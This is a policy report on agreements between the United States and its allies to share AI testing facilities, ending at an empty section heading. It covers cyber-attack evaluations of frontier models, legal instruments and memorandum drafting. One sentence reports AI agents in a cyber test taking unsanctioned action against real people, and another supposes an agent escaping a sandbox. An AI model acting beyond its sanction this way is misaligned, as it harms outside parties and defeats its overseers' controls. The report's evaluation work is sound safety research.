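# Agreements between the United States and Allied Governments to Share AI Testbeds

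## AI testbeds and the agreements that cover them

An AI testbed is a set-up for testing AI systems under controlled conditions that another team can reproduce. Several governments run testbeds to find out what the most advanced AI models can do, and in particular whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies have begun to cooperate on this work through memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of what governments or agencies intend to do together and usually create no legal obligation. As of early December 2026, a handful of broader agreements each include a few lines on testing or measurement, but no published US memorandum with an ally deals with AI testbeds alone.

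### The parts of a testbed

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise," equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, including AI systems, to help evaluate their "functionality, trustworthiness, usability, and performance". The words "virtual or otherwise" suit international sharing because they cover testbeds made only of software, which one government can copy and send to another. Senator Todd Young and three co-sponsors introduced the bill, S. 3952, in February 2026. It is not law, and Modern Action, an advocacy site, lists it as in the Senate Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled.

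In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could attack a company's computers. The target was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). To take over the network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

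The institutes needed access to the model before they could test it, and access can be partial. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July but did not plan to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) until 27 July, and the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the company hosted the model. They tested the American models in the comparison with the safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. Developers often supply such versions. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that the public could not yet use. Developers grant this access to a particular agency,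 so a government that receives a copy of a testbed does not also receive access to the models.

The task suite is the set of exercises given to the model and the rules for scoring them. Here the exercise was the 32-step attack, and the score was the step the model reached. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the strongest American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached 11.

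The evaluation harness is the software that presents the task to the model, carries out the commands the model issues, and records and scores what happens. It is the easiest part of a testbed to share, and UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024.

Running the test takes computing power, because a single model could use up to a billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on a single network. The institutes made ten attempts and allowed 100 million tokens for each. This limit also affects the result, since UK AISI found in separate research that raising such caps changes the capability that a test measures.

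A sandbox, or isolated computing environment, keeps the attack away from real machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran Zero Energy, a later and harder simulated network, with the internet off. The institute has reason to be careful. Earlier in 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

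The last part is the human experts who build the network, check it and work out what a score means. The Last Ones, a test network, has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route through it. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI knew how the network was made, so they drew a narrower conclusion than a reader could easily have drawn from the score alone. They concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

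### Reasons to share and reasons to hold back

Zero Energy illustrates what it could cost to duplicate a testbed. UK AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Running a model on the finished network is cheap by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168, or about $2,000 in tokens for the whole series, excluding the machines that host the network. Most of the expense is therefore probably the builders' time, and a second government would save nearly all of it by borrowing the network.

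Testbeds also become obsolete. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, but Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. By the time an ally finished building its own equivalent, models might be too capable for it to be a useful test.

Written test questions are also slow to produce. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The partners announced their collaboration in February 2025, and DualChem, their first product, came out more than a year and a half later.

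Two institutes can publish conflicting findings about the same model without either having made a mistake, for example if one gives the model twice as many tokens or scores partial success differently. Errors in a testbed can also cause conflicting results. In Zero Energy, an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began from a better position than UK AISI had intended. If an ally had repeated the test on a corrected copy and found the models weaker, neither side could have explained the difference without comparing the two networks.

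However, a test may lose its value once it is shared, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason, and Scale keeps the DualChem data private. NIST (2026) takes the same approach in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which offers developers a "sequestered testbed", a closed environment where NIST runs their models on data they have not seen. Each partner that holds a copy of such data increases the risk of a leak.

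Some material is dangerous in itself. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. It makes an exception for sensitive details, as summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators should withhold details such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, cyber datasets, and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The record of a test run can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy, so a full log of a successful run would be useful to an attacker.

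Governments also consider national advantage. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the American centre's tasks, which include assessing the state of international competition, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. An ally that tests American models in order to regulate them could come into conflict with the centre over regulation, even though it is a partner in another of these tasks.

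The harness is public, so a partner can get it for free and without a memorandum. An ally would most like to borrow the networks and question sets that take months of expert work to build, but their owner also has the most reason to withhold them.

### The institutions

The American centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre has since become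 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISSI remains part of NIST, but control over it may be shifting. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the plan goes ahead, an ally may have to negotiate with the White House about facilities and staff that belong to NIST.

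UK AISI has operated since November 2023. The British government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Both bodies belong to a wider group founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance on good testing practice. AISI lists among its subjects how to make evaluations comparable, from the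 settings used to run a model to the criteria for scoring its answers. The Network's guidance helps two institutes test in the same way, each on its own equipment, while lending equipment is a matter for the bilateral agreements.

### The agreements so far

The earliest US agreement of this kind is a roadmap on tools for evaluating and measuring trustworthy AI. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials from both sides, issued it in December 2022, before any of the institutes above existed. The roadmap sets out plans for common terms, cooperation on technical standards, a shared collection of metrics and methods, and joint tracking of AI risks. These plans lay the groundwork for comparable tests, but the roadmap does not provide for joint testing.

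The US-UK memorandum of April 2024 introduced joint testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says the two governments intend to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. UK AISI's notice also mentions shared access to models.

In 2025 the Trump administration signed three Technology Prosperity Deals, memoranda that cover AI alongside other technologies such as quantum computing and fusion energy. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* and *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the deals "refocus" existing partnerships between the institutes on metrology (the science of measurement) and standards.

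| Date | Agreement | Signatories | On AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | US-EU roadmap | None; issued by the Trade and Technology Council | Shared metrics and methods |
| April 2024 | US-UK memorandum on AI safety | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan | At least one joint test; possible staff exchanges |
| 18 September 2025 | US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal | President Donald Trump; Prime Minister Keir Starmer | Metrology and standards; understanding advanced models; staff exchanges |
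| 28 October 2025 | US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal | Michael Kratsios; Science Minister Onoda Kimi | Metrology and standards; understanding advanced models |
| 29 October 2025 | US-South Korea Technology Prosperity Deal | Michael Kratsios; Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon | Metrology and standards |

The Japanese deal is far from an agreement on AI testbeds. For AI, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) names the two institutes and a shared mission but no facility. For fusion energy, it names the JT-60SA reactor in Japan. The word "testbeds" appears in the passage on telecommunications, where the two governments mention work with industry "in open testbeds" to shape standards for mobile networks. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither government to spend money. McKenzie (2025) reports in *US Signs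 Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that the South Korean deal is not binding either.

The agreements of 2026 do not provide for the United States and its allies to share AI testbeds. The White House's March *Fact Sheet* (2026) on relations with Japan announces a memorandum between Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the companies Fujitsu and NVIDIA, but its purpose is to speed up the development of computing architectures. In May, UK AISI concluded an agreement with Australia's institute on good practice in evaluation and on sharing research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. The United States is party to neither. The American text that most directly links testbeds to allies is still S. 3952, a U.S. Senate bill under which the centre would coordinate with allies and international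 partners on building testbeds.

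## Choosing the legal form and finding the authority to sign

The United States and an ally can record an agreement to share testbeds in a non-binding memorandum, an implementing arrangement, a binding executive agreement or a treaty. An implementing arrangement sets the terms of one project or facility under a broader text. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without going to the Senate as a treaty. The form determines what each side can demand of the other and how many officials have to approve the text before signing.

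### What each form can do

| Form | Money | Intellectual property and liability | Secrecy | Time before signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding memorandum | States what each side expects to pay | States intentions, which neither side can enforce | Relies on trust and on existing secrecy laws | No fixed period |
| Implementing arrangement | Can divide the costs of one project | Depends on its wording and on the text above it | Technical details can often stay unpublished | Short, if the text above it already exists |
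| Binding executive agreement | Can oblige a government to pay | Can settle who owns joint work and who pays for damage | Can oblige a partner to protect data | At least 60 days at the Commerce Department |
| Treaty | Can oblige a government to pay | As for an executive agreement | As for an executive agreement | Open-ended, because the Senate has to vote |

None of these forms supplies money by itself, because US agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates.

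The main argument for a memorandum is speed, which matters because testbeds can go out of date as fast as Zero Energy did. The Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) quotes a 2025 submission in which the US government praised such texts for allowing cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements".

The drawback is that the memorandum gives neither government a legal claim against the other if something goes wrong. Suppose an ally's staff leak a borrowed question set, or an AI agent escapes a borrowed sandbox and damages a company's computers. The memorandum can record which government expects to pay, but if that government refuses, the other can only stop cooperating.

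An implementing arrangement suits details that change often, such as which simulated network to lend, who receives accounts and when the loan ends, because technical staff can revise it without reopening the memorandum. However, it can be binding even if nobody intended that. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992), the order that governs how the department's staff negotiate with foreign governments, cautions that documents implementing an earlier agreement are often international agreements themselves. A drafter who wants a non-binding arrangement should therefore say so in both the arrangement and the memorandum.

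A binding executive agreement needs a source of legal authority. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the U.S. State Department's manual, lists three: an existing treaty, legislation, and the President's own constitutional powers. Congress can give permission before the negotiation or approve the result afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). It can also do both, letting officials negotiate and sign but requiring its approval before the agreement takes effect. Congress has already passed a statute permitting agreements with other countries on reciprocal use of military test facilities.

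Governments can make a science and technology framework agreement, an executive agreement that sets general terms for many later projects. Once the framework establishes who owns joint work and who is liable for damage, each testbed needs only an implementing arrangement that refers to those terms. An ally that already has a framework agreement with the United States should check whether that agreement covers software and test data before negotiating new terms.

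Classified tests probably require a binding agreement, whatever form the testbed arrangement takes. The Congressional Research Service lists recent executive agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. If an ally already has such an agreement, a non-binding memorandum on testbeds can rely on it. If not, the memorandum alone is unlikely to allow classified testing.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. To decide whether an agreement should be a treaty, the U.S. State Department considers factors including whether it creates commitments or risks for the whole nation, how formal it should be, how long it will last and how soon the governments need it. These factors weigh against a treaty for testbeds, because the agreement is technical and urgent and may need rewriting within a year. A treaty would give the cooperation a stronger political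 mandate, but an executive agreement could contain the same binding terms.

### Clearing a binding agreement

The State Department has to clear every binding agreement through the Circular 175 procedure, which takes its name from a departmental circular of 1955. The U.S. State Department manual sets out these steps:

1. Before negotiating a significant agreement, or even holding exploratory talks about one, officials obtain written authorisation from the Secretary of State or a delegate.
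2. They request it in an action memorandum, which covers plans for consulting Congress and for public comment. They attach the draft text, if there is one, and a legal memorandum on the authority for the agreement.
3. If the agreement promises funds, goods or services beyond the approved budget, the department confirms that the President's budget covers them or that the President has decided to seek the money.
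4. Officials obtain authority to sign, either in the original request or in a separate one. Permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign.
5. If there is a second language, a language officer certifies that both versions have the same meaning. Officials may be able to skip this step if the agreement states that the English text prevails.

The budget check could affect even a testbed agreement that involves no payments. Computing time and expert staff are plausibly "goods or services", so a promise to lend them for several years may need the same confirmation as a promise to pay.

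NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so Commerce has its own steps to complete first. Under the 1992 order, the responsible NIST official sends the draft to the department's General Counsel at least 60 days before the planned signing, and the General Counsel sends it to the State Department at least 50 days before. The order allows exceptions for unusual circumstances if the official explains the delay in writing. The order does not apply when another agency leads the negotiation, so this timetable could stop applying if the White House took over the talks.

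The centre could save time by writing one standard agreement for several allies. The State Department can give a blanket authorisation for a series of agreements that follow the same formula. For a text in an approved series, Commerce's deadlines fall to 30 and 20 days.

A non-binding memorandum does not need Circular 175 clearance, but someone has to decide that it really is non-binding. At Commerce, the General Counsel makes that judgement first. The U.S. Department of Commerce order lists several signs of a binding agreement:

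- The signatories are states or state agencies and intend to be legally bound.
- The text has political significance, or commits substantial funds beyond one fiscal year.
- It involves "continuing or substantial cooperation" in a scientific or technical activity, which includes exchanging information or pooling data.
- Its obligations are specific, with objective criteria for enforcing them.

Whether a document is legally binding depends more on its substance than its title. A useful testbed memorandum would show several of these signs of a binding agreement, because it would describe continuing technical cooperation in some detail. The clearest protection is to state explicitly that the participants do not intend to create legal obligations, in wording that matches the rest of the text. The order takes its criteria from a State Department regulation, which prevails if the two differ. The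 current version of the regulation, eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), is much newer than the order, so a negotiator should check the draft against it too.

### Telling Congress and the public

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements. It originally covered only binding agreements, but in 2022 Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The change took effect in September 2023, before the United States signed any of its AI memoranda with Britain, Japan or South Korea.

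The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* covers a non-binding text with a foreign government if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. The State Department judges this partly by how important the text is to relations with the other country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. A narrow memorandum on sharing test software might not meet this test, but the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can still bring it under the Act by writing to the Secretary of State. The senior minority member of the Senate committee did so in April 2025 for US arrangements with El Salvador on detention, and the department then submitted the text.

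The agency has 15 days after concluding a qualifying memorandum to send the State Department the text and an explanation of its legal authority. The department reports new texts to Congress every month and, at least once every 120 days, publishes those that have taken effect.

The law exempts non-binding texts that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An ally could therefore sign a memorandum with the Defense Department that is never published, while nearly the same memorandum with CAISI would have to appear on a government website. Choosing the Defense Department only to avoid publication would be a mistake, because CAISI has the testing agreements with developers.

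The State Department does not have to publish a project annex that mainly sets technical details if it has already published the agreement or memorandum the annex falls under. The participants can therefore protect a testbed by putting the general terms in the published memorandum and the network designs and security settings in a later annex. Congress may still see the annex, since the senior members of the two committees can request implementing documents and the Secretary of State then has 30 days to provide them. If the participants conclude the annex together with the memorandum, it counts as part of the memorandum's text for reporting to Congress, and the law requires officials to read "together" broadly. Classified texts, and others that US law protects from disclosure, are also exempt from publication.

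The Congressional Research Service reviewed the legal authority given for the agreements in the State Department's published reports through July 2026. For every non-binding instrument, the department relied only on the President's power under Article II of the Constitution to represent the country in foreign affairs. For binding executive agreements, it relied most often on statutes. CAISSI therefore does not need a new law to sign a non-binding memorandum with an ally, although a new law would make a binding agreement easier to defend.

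GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the State Department was late in reporting 22 of 88 qualifying non-binding instruments. It also estimated that the department missed the 120-day publication deadline for about half of all instruments, binding and non-binding. GAO recommended written procedures and a website that is easier to search.

It is unclear whether the State Department reported the AI memoranda. The 2024 US-UK memorandum and the three Technology Prosperity Deals came after the new rules took effect. The deals, at least, look significant enough to qualify, since the President announced them as part of relations with major allies. The Congressional Research Service's examples include only one AI text, a multilateral understanding on military uses of AI. The department publishes non-binding texts in downloadable files organised by month. The files for April 2024, September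 2025 and October 2025 are the first places to look, though a text reported late could appear in a later file.

The full text of the 2024 US-UK memorandum does not appear to be public. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a note that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum, and the American announcement is a press release. These documents show that the two institutes planned a joint test, but not how they meant to handle costs, confidential data or disagreements. Japan's Technology Prosperity Deal is a better model for drafting because the Cabinet Office of Japan published that memorandum itself.

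### Who can open the testbed

The Commerce Department can sign only for facilities it controls. Many of the American facilities an ally might want to use belong to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have supercomputers, nuclear expertise and classified sites.

Commerce needed a memorandum to work with Energy, even though both are US departments. They signed it in 2024 to test advanced models together, including classified tests of chemical and biological risks. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute can lend their expertise to Energy and its laboratories. The announcement also mentions Energy's AI testbeds, but it describes no right for Commerce to use them and no role for foreign partners, so an ally would have to ask Energy separately.

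Congress has considered giving NIST firmer access. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Ben Ray Luján and four colleagues introduced in May 2025, would require the two departments to sign a memorandum within 180 days and reassess it every two years. The memorandum would have to give NIST and other agencies access to Energy's staff and facilities "as may be necessary and as determined by the Secretary of Energy", so Energy would still make the final decision. The programme would develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use, and the bill makes no provision for allied access.

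An ally that wants to use an Energy laboratory should therefore ask Energy to sign the memorandum alongside Commerce, or sign an implementing arrangement with Energy or the laboratory. Argonne National Laboratory's 2026 memorandum with RIKEN and two companies is a precedent for a laboratory joining an agreement in its own name, though not for AI testing. If the ally only wants to exchange software and question sets that NIST owns, Commerce's signature may be enough.

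### The Senate bill on testbeds with allies

S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, deals with allies in two places. Section 101 would establish the American centre in law for the first time, under its earlier name, CAISI. One of the centre's functions, set out in a new section 22B(c)(1)(B) of the law governing NIST, would be "coordinating on building testbeds and test environments with allies and international partners".

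This wording would be of limited help to an ally. It covers coordination on building testbeds but does not mention lending existing ones, and it does not explicitly empower the centre to conclude binding agreements. Officials might still be able to rely on it, because the State Department has sometimes cited statutes that grant no such power as authority for executive agreements. The wording would help more by making the centre more stable. The centre exists only because the executive branch created it, so a future administration could close it and leave the ally without a partner.

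Section 102 of the U.S. Senate bill would set up a seven-year joint testbed programme between the Departments of Commerce and Energy, which could use national laboratories. The programme would give priority to security risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would use classified testbeds if necessary. The list of partners covers American laboratories and agencies and "public and private sector entities", but does not explicitly mention foreign governments. The Energy Department would normally charge for its resources. A separate rule would restrict access to confidential material that companies provide, which could prevent the centre from passing it to an ally.

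Section 111 would direct the head of NIST to seek coalitions with "like-minded governments" on AI standards and research, including the sharing of data, expertise and resources. The coalitions would use existing bilateral and multilateral agreements as far as practicable. The Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and State, together with an official whom the section calls only "the Director", would set "technology trust criteria" for members. These criteria have two aims:

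- Every partner country should have a high level of scientific and technological advancement.
- The coalition should support the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, such as openness and consensus.

The officials would also have to ensure that each member has sufficient intellectual property protection, safety standards and risk management. Members would need to develop and coordinate research security measures and export controls. China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that it had met the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization.

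Britain and Japan would probably meet these conditions easily. Kenya belongs to the Network, but officials could dispute whether it meets the requirement for scientific advancement. The bill allows separate cooperation with emerging economies. It also applies the trust criteria only to the coalitions in section 111, so the centre could apparently build a testbed with an ally under section 101 without first admitting that ally to a coalition.

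The bill has made little progress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024. The current version still appears to be before that committee. In spring 2026, congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, listed no action since the bill's introduction. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the sponsors, released a broader framework for AI legislation that includes a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

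Related proposals have advanced further in the House. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The draft also provides for a testbed programme and coalitions with like-minded governments, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Later that month, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

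The larger draft was split into separate bills, and the Science Committee cleared those before it over the summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that the House could combine them into one bill for a vote in December. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

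## Writing the memorandum clause by clause

The United States and an ally can draft a testbed memorandum without waiting for Congress, and they can take most of it from two existing documents. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the full text of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025, has a preamble and four short parts: purpose, areas of cooperation, operation and discontinuation, and a timeline. The official summary of the April 2024 US-UK memorandum has more specific language on testing. Neither document covers the loan of a testbed, so the participants would have to write those terms themselves, probably in an annex.

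### Purpose and areas of cooperation

The stated purpose of the 2025 deal is to "enable collaboration towards joint opportunities of mutual interest" in strategic fields such as AI, nuclear power and quantum technologies. Ministers can fit almost any project under such a broad purpose, but it gives the owner of a testbed little protection. If a borrower used the owner's question set to build a regulatory case against an American developer, the owner would have no basis in the text for objecting. A testbed memorandum needs a narrower purpose, such as measuring advanced AI models' capabilities in ways that both institutes can reproduce.

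The areas of cooperation follow the words "including but not limited to", so the governments can take up a new subject without amending the text. That is sensible for a general memorandum on a fast-moving technology, but a loan needs a closed list so that both sides can be sure what the owner has lent.

### The testing clauses

The UK government summary of the 2024 memorandum and Donelan's (2024) statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, list the same plans for the two institutes. The institutes would develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including the underlying "methodologies, infrastructures and processes". Of all the American texts, this comes closest to a shared AI testbed. However, the institutes could share an approach to infrastructure by building separate networks to a common design, without either using the other's.

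The institutes also intended to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the best-drafted item in the list because it sets a minimum number, so an outsider can tell whether the institutes have done it, and because they don't have to negotiate with a developer for pre-release access.

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes would "share model access". Neither the official summary nor Donelan's statement includes this. The memorandum may contain such a clause, or the announcement may have overstated the terms. An ally that wants shared access to models should ask for it explicitly rather than rely on the 2024 text as a precedent.

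By September 2025 the aims had changed. The 2024 summary refers throughout to AI safety, and to managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In the 2025 deal, the institutes have a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", and the governments want to use their expertise in measurement and evaluation to "enable adoption and advance our collective security". The passage on AI does not contain the word "safety", and it leaves out the joint test and the shared infrastructure. Instead, the institutes intend to work towards best practices in metrology and standards and to improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities. Joint tests could serve those aims, but the text does not call for any.

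It is unclear whether the 2025 deal replaced the earlier promise of a joint test. The deal is not intended to "alter or affect any existing agreements" between the participants, which suggests the 2024 memorandum continues alongside it. But "agreements" could mean only binding ones. A new memorandum should name the older texts and state whether it replaces them.

The 2025 deal is more concrete about other technologies. For quantum computing, the two governments plan a benchmarking taskforce and intend to test sensors at national laboratories. For fusion, they intend to coordinate the "use of experimental facilities and data". For scientific research that uses AI, they plan to allocate computing time through each country's existing research programmes. A negotiator could adapt any of this wording to AI testing and point out that both governments have already accepted it in another field.

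The US-Japan deal, signed on 28 October 2025, has a testing clause much like the British one, with three differences. The text from Japan's Cabinet Office refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between the institutes, where the British text has only "advancing". It extends the work beyond advanced models to "sector-specific applications", which would cover systems built for a particular industry. It also leaves out staff exchange between the institutes.

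The South Korean deal, signed a day later, appears narrower. The White House summary mentions only refocusing the institutes' partnership on "metrology and standards innovation", and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the clause the same way. Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) reports that, elsewhere in the deal, the governments intend to support exchanges among researchers in general. Korean testers might be able to use that provision to visit the American centre, although it was not written for them.

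### Staff exchange and information sharing

The US-UK wording on staff exchanges became firmer between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the institutes intended to "explore personnel exchanges", which a single meeting could have satisfied. The 2025 deal refers to "exchanging talent between the Institutes". Neither the deal nor the 2024 summary covers who pays a visitor's salary, which tests a visitor may see, or whether the visitor may use that knowledge after going home. The last point matters most for a testbed, because a visitor who has spent six months working on a secret question set will take knowledge of it home.

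Under the 2024 clause on information, the institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The laws and regulations include secrecy, privacy and export rules, but contracts probably have more effect in practice. Developers give an institute access to unreleased models under agreements that can restrict what it passes on, so a company's contract can block an exchange that both governments want. The clause lets the institute honour such a contract without departing from the memorandum. An ally that expects test results on unreleased American models should therefore ask whether the American centre's contracts permit it to share them.

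### Money and legal effect

Nearly every sentence about cooperation in the 2025 deal uses "intend to" where a treaty would use "shall". A government that fails to do what it "intends" to do breaks no legal obligation. Likewise, the signatories are "Participants", the text "becomes operative" rather than entering into force, and a government "discontinues" it rather than terminating it. A drafter should use these words throughout, since a single "shall" in an annex would give a lawyer grounds to argue that the governments meant to bind themselves there.

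The deal also expressly states that it creates no legally binding obligations, which fits the choice of a non-binding form for speed. The Japanese version goes further and rules out binding rights and obligations under both international law and the domestic law of either country, which makes it harder for anyone to present the text to a national court as a contract. The Japanese wording is the better model for a testbed memorandum because people ordinarily buy and sell computing services and software under contract.

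Neither the British nor the Japanese text commits the participants to spend money, and McKenzie reports the same of the South Korean deal. The British text mentions "joint funding opportunities" for research, but each government would have to approve the money separately. Canada, for example, made its own commitment to contribute to the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

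The clause on existing agreements can help with intellectual property, because a testbed annex could refer to any ownership terms in those agreements. Japan and South Korea already have formal science and technology agreements with the United States, and Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House science official, told McKenzie that the new deals were designed not to conflict with them. South Korea's agreement was extended for ten years in 2023. Japan's was extended for only 18 months in July 2024, to around January 2026, so a drafter would need to confirm that it has been renewed before relying on it.

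### Start, amendment, review and ending

| Text | Start | Ending | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, 2024 | Immediately | Not published | Not published |
| US-UK deal, 2025 | After "substantive progress" on a trade deal | Written notice; 180 days if the two sides choose no other date | Ministerial group within six months of the start; talks every year |
| US-Japan deal, 2025 | When both have signed | Written notice; 180 days if the two sides choose no other date | None in the text |
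| US-South Korea deal, 2025 | On the last signature | Mutual decision or written notice | Working group announced in February 2026 |

The 2024 memorandum took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The 2025 US-UK deal instead becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" in formalising and carrying out the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate US-UK arrangement on trade. The text does not define substantive progress or specify who decides when the two countries have made it. A disagreement about tariffs could therefore delay cooperation between the two countries' testing institutes.

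The vague start also weakens the review clause by leaving it without a fixed deadline. The governments intend to convene a ministerial working group within six months of the deal becoming operative. If it had become operative on the day of signing, the deadline would have been 18 March 2026. A testbed memorandum should begin on the date of the last signature, as the South Korean deal does.

The ministerial group is meant to set priorities and oversee joint projects, and the governments also intend to hold formal talks within a year of the start and annually after that. These arrangements are a reasonable way to decide whether to continue a programme, but they are unsuited to routine decisions such as which institute uses a simulated network on a given day. The testbed therefore also needs a named official on each side who can settle such questions.

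South Korea and the United States later added a review body to their deal, agreeing in February 2026 to launch a working group to carry it out, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported that the State Department would help coordinate the group, which would have subcommittees for particular technologies and present its results to a joint science committee in the second half of the year. The State Department had closed its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation in 2025, McKenzie reports, so the Korean side may be dealing with officials who are new to this work.

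The participants in the US-UK deal can amend it "by written mutual decision", which an exchange of letters would satisfy. Either side can end it by giving written notice, after which the two governments choose an end date together. If they cannot agree on one, the deal is expected to end 180 days after the notice is delivered. That is enough time to finish a series of tests, but much too long if one side is leaving because the other leaked the test questions.

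Even a memorandum that starts on time may produce no results for a while. Donovan warned that new projects under the Japanese and Korean deals might need a full proposal and review process in each country, and that "it could be years" before they produced tangible results. An annex that already names the testbed, the users and the contacts would remove some of that delay.

### The partnership between Britain and Canada

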